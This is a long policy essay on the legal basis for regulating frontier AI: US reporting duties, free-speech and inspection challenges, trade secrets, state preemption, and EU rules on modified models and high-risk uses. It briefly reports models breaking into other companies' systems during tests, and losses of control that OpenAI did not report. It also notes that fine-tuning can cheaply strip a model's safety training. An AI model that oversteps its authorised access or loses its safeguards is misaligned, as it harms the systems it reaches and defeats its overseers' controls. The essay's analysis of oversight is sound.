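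The order told Commerce to collect reports from any company that was training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23, a tenth of the compute used to train the protein model ESM3. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. Commerce proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

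Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A later White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The revocation took away federal officials' main compulsory source of information on planned training runs, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

It therefore remains unknown whether the reporting rule was lawful. Its defenders could point out that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model capable of serious cyberattacks could threaten. Critics thought the government had stretched a law about military supplies to cover software safety.

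The Supreme Court strengthened the critics' position in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the federal observers they had to carry on their boats. For 40 years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress wants AI companies to pay for government evaluators in their offices, it would be wise to write that into the law.

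Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency broad discretion by statute. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. That wording is a good argument for the authority to require the 2023 reports, but a much weaker one for requiring approval before release, which the section does not mention. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court also required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, which would probably include a licensing system for frontier models.

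The same doubt applies to the export-control directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the legal authorities behind it potentially questionable and notes that their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. The government can reply that export law has long restricted giving sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. A company would also struggle to test the directive's legality in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the usual judicial review of agency actions.

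It is settled law that an agency needs a statute to demand information from a company, but it is unclear how far existing statutes cover AI. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by stating what an agency may demand and what happens if a company refuses.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

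- Strict scrutiny is the starting point for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which Ohio wanted a lawyer's advertisement to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

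Until 2018, courts usually applied the *Zauderer* test to laws requiring companies to publish facts about their products. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices, including one about state-funded abortion. The Court held that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that many other kinds of required statements are controversial too. Judges have accepted this argument for some cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

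Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that the state could require companies to publish their existing policies, but not to take positions on disputed subjects in the state's terms. In a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, the court blocked a requirement for online services to assess their risk of exposing children to harmful content. Those assessments were for the state, not the public, so a reporting requirement may still violate the First Amendment even if the reports are confidential.

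### The challenge to California's training-data law

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is asking the same court to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling that Judge Jesus Bernal issued in March. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

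xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing bias in their data. Judge Bernal found nothing in the law that did so. He reasoned that customers might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. This made the summary commercial speech. He chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because the evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or demanded more than necessary.

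The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could repeatedly interrupt enforcement of such laws while models become more capable.

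The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* makes the best argument for the state under free-speech law. The institute thinks governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about products, because such laws help people make informed decisions. xAI's narrower reading would protect companies from political demands presented as consumer information, but it could also endanger ordinary financial and safety disclosures.

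### What a climate ruling means for frontier laws

The latest guide to how the Ninth Circuit might treat SB 53 is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws that a divided panel decided on 9 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the panel distinguished facts about a company's own operations from predictions and from other people's conduct. The last column of the table below gives the closest AI equivalents, which no court has yet considered on this basis.

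| Required climate report | What the panel decided | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial speech; probably constitutional | Training compute, data sources, the tests a developer ran |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Not commercial speech; probably unconstitutional | How other businesses use a developer's model |
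| Climate risks to the company and its plans for them | Not commercial speech; probably unconstitutional | Forecasts of catastrophic risk |

The Ninth Circuit majority wrote that figures on a company's own emissions "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority treated climate-risk reports differently because they called for subjective judgements about future laws, lawsuits and business strategy. These findings are preliminary, and further appeals are likely.

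By this reasoning, SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework looks fairly secure. The company describes its own practices and sets its own danger thresholds, so it doesn't have to adopt California's opinion of AI. Critics dislike that freedom, but it makes the law easier to defend in court. The requirement to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments is more open to challenge because it calls for a prediction. California could answer that SB 53 requires the results of assessments the company has already made, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors.

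The state would still need evidence. The panel relied on studies showing that mandatory reports had cut emissions from companies' own operations by 7% to 8%. AI safety reports are too new for anyone to have comparable figures. California does have better evidence that voluntary disclosure is inadequate, and it could use OpenAI's unreported losses of control to show why the public needs more.

The middle row of the table matters most for oversight of how people use models. A state could probably require a developer to count requests on its own servers. Requiring it to find out what thousands of employers and hospitals did with the model's answers would look more like the failed emissions rule, which the panel objected to because companies would have to collect information from others or rely on rough estimates.

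The First Amendment's basic protection against compelled speech is settled, but how it applies to AI safety reports is not. It would also limit what Congress could require. A federal law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it asked for facts instead of opinions, or if it regulated conduct directly, for example by requiring a particular test.

### Model weights as speech

Blocking the publication of weights raises the opposite problem, because the government would be silencing a developer. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

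The nearest precedents for weights concern software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The government treated the program as a weapon and required an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could reconsider the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It treated the program as speech, but allowed the government to restrict what the program did.

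A developer could argue that researchers learn from published weights much as programmers learn from code. The government could answer that nobody writes or reads weights as sentences, and that their main purpose is to make a machine work. The DVD case suggests a compromise in which weights get some protection but the government may restrict a function proven to be dangerous. No court appears to have decided the question.

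If courts treated a ban as censorship, they might put the burden of proof on the government and require a quick court decision, as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) did for film licensing. That would undercut the main attraction of an approval system for AI models, because its supporters want the developer to bear the burden of proof. Congress couldn't remove these requirements for weights that count as speech, but it could limit a ban to models that fail specified tests and guarantee a prompt hearing.

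Rules for a model that customers use through an API should be easier to defend, because the company sells a service and does not release the weights. Companies may still argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, but other courts may disagree.

### Inspectors inside the company

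The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. But the Court allowed the agency to get a warrant without warning the owner, and without suspecting a violation if it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

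Warrantless inspections are lawful in a few "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned police searches of a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the surprise inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion by telling owners what to expect. The Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down a rule that let police examine hotels' guest registers on demand, and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

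The resident evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act might read a company's internal messages and security logs every day. A company could argue that AI development is not on the Court's list and that most of it has never been under close government supervision. It would also say that having officials permanently on site is far more intrusive than an occasional visit.

The best reply comes from a mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). The Court said it would be absurd to judge an industry only by how long the government had regulated it, because inspectors could then never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. Frontier AI has a better claim than hotels to be such an industry, especially after models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Still, five justices in *Patel* were unwilling to extend the exception far, so a law that depended entirely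 on it would be risky.

Congress could avoid that risk by having a judge approve an inspection plan each year that specified the offices, computer systems and records evaluators could examine. For most other records, *Patel* requires only that a company be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before officials punish it for refusing. Objections would delay inspectors, so a law might also require the company to preserve its logs in the meantime.

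These rules might still apply to audits by private firms. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal regulations required or strongly encouraged them. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily, as the signatories of the White House accord have promised to do, has much weaker grounds to object.

Forced access can also raise a question of property rights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had to pay farms if it forced them to admit union organisers. But it said that governments can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. An approval law that made inspection a condition of releasing a model would therefore be easier to defend in court than a law that only gave outsiders a right to enter. The rules for ordinary inspections are settled, but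 courts have not tested how they apply to evaluators who stay inside an AI company.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given federal regulators data on its pesticides, and objected when the government wanted to use and disclose some of it. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on the legal protections in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

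Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality, so revealing data submitted in those years could amount to a taking. After 1978, the law warned companies that the government might disclose their data, so a company that chose to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Even for the protected years, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the programme.

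xAI relies on this part of the Constitution as well as the First Amendment. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that AB 2013 also applies to models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. A developer could say that it had no warning when it built them. The argument is much weaker for a model built after the law passed.

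xAI must also show that a high-level summary would reveal something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted very general summaries, and if California accepts them, xAI would have to explain why its own would do more damage. Judge Bernal was not persuaded. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

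Advance notice may not always be enough to make a disclosure law valid. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The state had given plenty of warning, but several judges thought the state could not make companies surrender valuable secrets merely to keep selling a legal product. An AI developer could make the same argument against a law requiring it to publish its training methods.

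Confidential reports largely avoid the problem, since a secret loses little value if only a few officials know it. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Companies may still worry about leaks, or about an evaluator who later joins a competitor. Regulators also have reason to be careful about promising secrecy, because under *Monsanto* a government that guarantees it may have to pay if it later publishes the material.

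Under settled law, trade secrets can be property, and notice matters. Which facts about training count as secrets will vary by company. Congress could write clear notice into a law, limit publication and provide compensation, but it could not abolish the right to be paid for a taking.

### State laws and the national market

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden national trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. AI companies sell the same models nationwide, so a strict rule in one large state can affect the whole country.

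In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from other states. The farmers argued California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, which applied equally to Californian farms. It said a state law was not invalid just because it had large effects in other states.

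A state can therefore probably set conditions on models sold there, even if companies respond by changing how they train models everywhere. The best argument against state authority concerns models that never enter the state's market. The Court left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. California has an obvious link to a model that a San Francisco company uses in its own offices. New York's claim to information about that model is weaker, though the company's sales in New York may be enough to support it. The pork ruling settles the general point, but nobody has tested it on internal AI use.

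The Trump administration takes a broader view of the limit. Its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), accused states of sometimes regulating "beyond State borders". It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and agencies to consider withholding grants, including broadband funding, from states that kept them.

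The order could not cancel those laws itself, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* notes. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order that rests on no statute does not. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that "only Congress can preempt state laws", though an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. The order also tried this route by asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The commission would need to find authority for the standard in communications statutes, which brings back the problem in *Loper Bright*. The threat to grants has a similar weakness, because agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress allows.

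The task force started work in January 2026. In April the Justice Department joined an xAI lawsuit against Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the December order singled out. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. Legislators replaced the law in May. The federal government therefore pressured Colorado without winning a ruling, although businesses had lobbied against the law long before the department intervened.

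ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. Only Congress could block most of these state regulations at once.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a narrower restriction. States could not make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, the federal government would take over much of what the state frontier laws do.

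The federal side of the bargain included duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditors would return every six months and see unredacted records. Companies would have to report incidents even if no actual harm had occurred. They could face fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

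The draft would also have moved CAISI out of the federal standards institute, given it $100 million a year and made it a regulator. Commerce could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock considers this a major improvement on California's law, under which xAI can comply with a short, general document. He argues a federal agency has far more capacity to write and enforce detailed rules than any state. But he doubts Commerce would make this a priority, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

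The draft would have let states enforce general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws on activities after deployment, including the distribution and use of AI products. People who want to regulate the use of AI rather than its development favor a similar division, though the draft would have had the federal government regulate development.

It would be difficult to decide what counts as development. The draft defined it as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The freeze would most obviously cover the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some commentators thought it would cover only those laws, in which case, Bullock says, most AI safety advocates might accept the trade.

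He expects courts to read it more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the freeze by banning the sale of models not trained in a certain way.

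Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override AB 2013, parts of Colorado's new law, and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It is less clear whether the draft would override child-safety rules for chatbots. A rule requiring an on-screen warning concerns deployment, but a court might decide that a rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm regulates development if a company can comply only by retraining its model. The opposing argument is that "specifically regulating" is narrower than the "relating to" wording in some other federal laws, so courts may leave in place rules that affect training only indirectly.

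Congress clearly has the power to override state laws on a national industry. But it has to do so by regulating companies or giving them rights, because *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) forbids it from ordering states not to legislate. The Court also accepted that a federal law may be worded as "no state shall" if its real effect is to free businesses from state rules, as a law deregulating airlines does. The Great American AI Act would probably pass this test, since it would regulate developers and protect them from competing state duties.

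The bargain would give companies a single set of rules and federal officials powers that no state can match. But Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would also block state laws that legislators have not yet thought of. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and three years is a long time in this industry. The three federal bills that followed would leave stronger state laws in place.

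The freeze could also affect businesses that adapt other companies' models. Because the draft counted fine-tuning as development, the freeze might cover a state rule on how a medical software firm retrains a general model, if that firm counted as a developer. It would not cover a rule on how a hospital uses the finished product.

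## Why modified models and applications are harder to supervise

Any government with authority over a medical software firm would first have to find out that the firm had retrained a model and what had changed. Supporters of regulating how AI is used think officials can manage this because governments already police employers, banks and hospitals. Supporters of controls on developers doubt that anyone can keep track of a model once thousands of businesses have adapted it.

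### Thousands of downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines this problem with a focus on the EU and the UK. Its definition of downstream developers covers people who train an existing model further and people who only change the software around it, for example so that it can browse the web or work as an agent. The group includes hobbyists, academics, start-ups, multinational companies and criminals.

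Nobody has a full count of modified models and applications. Williams and colleagues note that the hosting site Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers adapt OpenAI's models, grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. These figures are old, and the second probably includes many customers who never changed a model, but both are far larger than the few dozen companies that received the AI Office's requests in August 2026.

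The original developer and the downstream developer each lack information the other has. A company that trains a model on its customer-service records may not know how the original developer taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it may not notice if the new training weakens those refusals. The original developer knows which refusals matter but cannot foresee every change customers will make. Which developer knows more also depends on how the model was released, since a downstream developer can examine the whole model if the weights are open, and the original developer can watch changes made through an API.

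Researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that people can cheaply undo a model's safety training while keeping most of its capabilities. Businesses sometimes do so by accident when they train a model further, even on harmless data. Even if a developer passes every inspection, a modified copy of its model could therefore lack the safeguards the inspectors checked.

Williams and colleagues concede that verified examples of modified models causing harm are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this is because it is hard to prove that a particular change caused a particular harm, and because journalists usually report how someone misused a product without asking whether anyone had modified the underlying model. Both explanations are plausible, but the shortage of examples is a good reason to collect better evidence before imposing duties on thousands of small businesses.

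### Three ways to deal with modification

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly. Officials could then act against a dangerous modification themselves, and honest businesses would know what the law requires of them. Even from a duty to register, the government would learn who is modifying powerful models. The disadvantage is the number of businesses involved. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Some would leave the market, and some would ignore the rules because they expected no one to check. Others would try to comply but lack enough access to the model to test it properly.

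Williams and colleagues sketch a narrow version of this approach. It would apply only to people who modify a model the law already covers, and only if they knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reason to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register, then show either that the modification had not raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with the risk. A firm that trains a model on its customer-service records would not have to register. But someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to register, so the rule would mainly help officials punish that person after someone else has found them.

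Another option is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification. The developer could test how dangerous its model becomes when others adapt it, check who its customers are, limit how much they can retrain the model, and watch for signs that they have weakened its safeguards. Many developers already do some of this, and officials would have only a few companies to supervise. However, developers might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, or invade customers' privacy by keeping their data too long. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids the parent to do. Most of these measures don't work for open weights, because the developer has no customer account to monitor or close.

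The third option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to downstream developers, without passing new rules. This would be the cheapest option, but an injured person may struggle to prove whether the original or the downstream developer was careless, and a small firm with little money may ignore the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance now, address modification risks in any rules for original developers, and add duties for some downstream developers if the evidence shows a need. This order makes sense for models that customers reach through an API, but it leaves the largest gap for open-weight models, because the original developer can do least about them after release.

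Original developers may be able to do more before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small open models. These models withstood much longer attempts to teach them the subject than models with other safeguards did. However, they could still use such information if someone supplied it.

### The EU's one-third rule

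The EU's AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but it does not specify how large the change must be. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers, a downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

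The model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice Belfield's estimate for the whole of GPT-4. Fine-tuning does not usually change the number of parameters, so the downstream developer would have to train the model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. A fine-tune that used 1% of the original compute would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 200 billion tokens, and would need to be 33 times larger to reach it.

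The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data requires more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also argued that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. It expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first and described the rule as primarily "forward-looking".

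Many downstream developers cannot apply the test because the original developer has not published the original model's training compute. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. As a result, for the model in the example, a downstream developer who knows the original compute may use 12 times as much compute before becoming a provider as one who doesn't.

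Williams and colleagues suggest that compute could be one of several signs that a modification is risky, with the cutoff at perhaps 10% of the threshold at which the law covers original models. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP.

| For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Compute for the modification | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| EU line if the original compute is known | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 33% |
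| EU line if nobody outside can know or estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8% |
| A fine-tune at 1% | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1% |
| Line suggested by Williams and colleagues, applied to the EU | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.8% |

A downstream developer whose changes to a model exceed the EU's threshold must document only those changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the downstream developer takes on the extra duties for such models.

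The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies. The original provider could argue that it never made the altered version, and the downstream developer could argue that it is not a provider. For fine-tuning through an API, the guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. That points towards the original provider, which still holds the weights.

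The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that a much smaller modification had changed a model significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads the guidelines as calling for case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says businesses will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and uses the one-third test to define those circumstances. A company that relied on this assurance would have strong grounds to complain if the AI Office later fined it for a 1% fine-tune. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

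The one-third figure does not appear to have changed since. The EU revised the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone duties and add bans, and the AI Office issued a new set of answers on general-purpose models that year. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, under these answers duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

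### What a cheap modification can change

The one-third rule makes sense if large changes in capability require a lot of compute. Tom Davidson and colleagues had already found evidence against this in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They estimated how much more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from each of several techniques applied to a finished model, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools, writing better prompts and having it choose among several answers. If a technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 on a task, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses the technique performs the task as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that doesn't.

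Most of the techniques studied had a gain of more than 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Better prompts, and software that lets a model work as an agent, need no further training, so a test based on training compute does not capture them.

These results come from models several generations old, and each gain applied to particular benchmarks. But early reasoning models provided more striking examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also made it spend longer on each problem. It then correctly answered 17 of 30 questions from a difficult mathematics competition, up from 8. By the usual formula, the original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tune cannot have used much more than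 2.5 × 10^19, less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

DeepSeek's R1 is a larger example. The company reported that turning its V3 base model into this reasoning model took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the amount it had used for V3. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but it had published V3's weights, so another company with the same skills could have done the same work and stayed far below the one-third threshold.

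Developers now do much more of this training themselves before release, so someone who modifies a late-2026 model may find fewer easy ways to improve its general ability. That may limit how far modified models surpass the originals. But it protects a model's safeguards much less, and it doesn't stop someone from adding a specialised skill that the original developer decided to leave out.

Compute is therefore a worse guide to the danger of a modification than to the danger of a new model. A company that trains a model on seven trillion more tokens of poetry would become a provider, while one that uses little compute to remove the safeguards from a very capable model probably would not. A rule based on what someone has knowingly changed would make more sense. California's law doesn't fill this gap, because it counts people as frontier developers only if they use more than 10^26 operations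 themselves.

Some rules ban certain models or systems regardless of how much they were modified. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence that covers models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. These bans are easy to justify because nobody needs to weigh the benefits of such a system. Most modifications have legitimate uses, so legislators can't simply forbid them.

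### The EU's high-risk rules

Most organisations that use AI never change a model's weights. They buy an application or connect a model to their own software, and the AI Act regulates them according to what the application is for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling safety equipment in transport or surgery.

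The provider of a high-risk system will have the most obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must confirm that the system meets these requirements, in some cases with an outside assessor. Afterwards, it must monitor how the system performs.

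Deployers have lighter duties. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using it. These logs and assessments would give officials evidence about how AI is used, which the developer of the underlying model does not have.

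A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system for a high-risk purpose that the original provider did not intend. A small employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on the full duties of a provider, probably without knowing it. The rule closes a loophole, but officials would have trouble finding such an employer because nobody has supplied it with a specialised product.

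None of this applies yet. Under the Act's original text, the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

The rules were delayed partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Postponing the rules spared companies from guessing what compliance meant, but it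 also left people who apply for jobs and loans without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

Some duties on applications did start on 2 August 2026. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must label it. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people they use it on. Ordinary users can check whether some of these duties are met, so those duties are easier to enforce than a duty to use suitable data.

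### National authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but member states have to police most applications. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which takes action against unlawful systems, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both. Another twelve had draft laws, had made announcements or had named one, and six had named neither.

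Italy was the only one of the EU's four largest economies among the nine. Germany, France and Spain were still waiting for legislation, although Spain had set up a specialised AI agency in 2023. Countries have also organised the work differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. The Irish approach uses people who know each industry, but all 15 bodies will need some technical expertise in AI.

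Even the count of nine may be too high. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark, where a law naming the authorities took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country still had not appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints. The two accounts may describe different stages, since a country can name an authority in law before that authority is ready to take complaints.

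The delay to the high-risk rules gives governments time to catch up. The European Commission acknowledged in July 2026 that enforcement would depend on countries naming authorities and giving them enough resources. It is too early to judge how well European authorities can supervise deployers, so the best evidence comes from a smaller law that has been in force longer.

### New York City's hiring law

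New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

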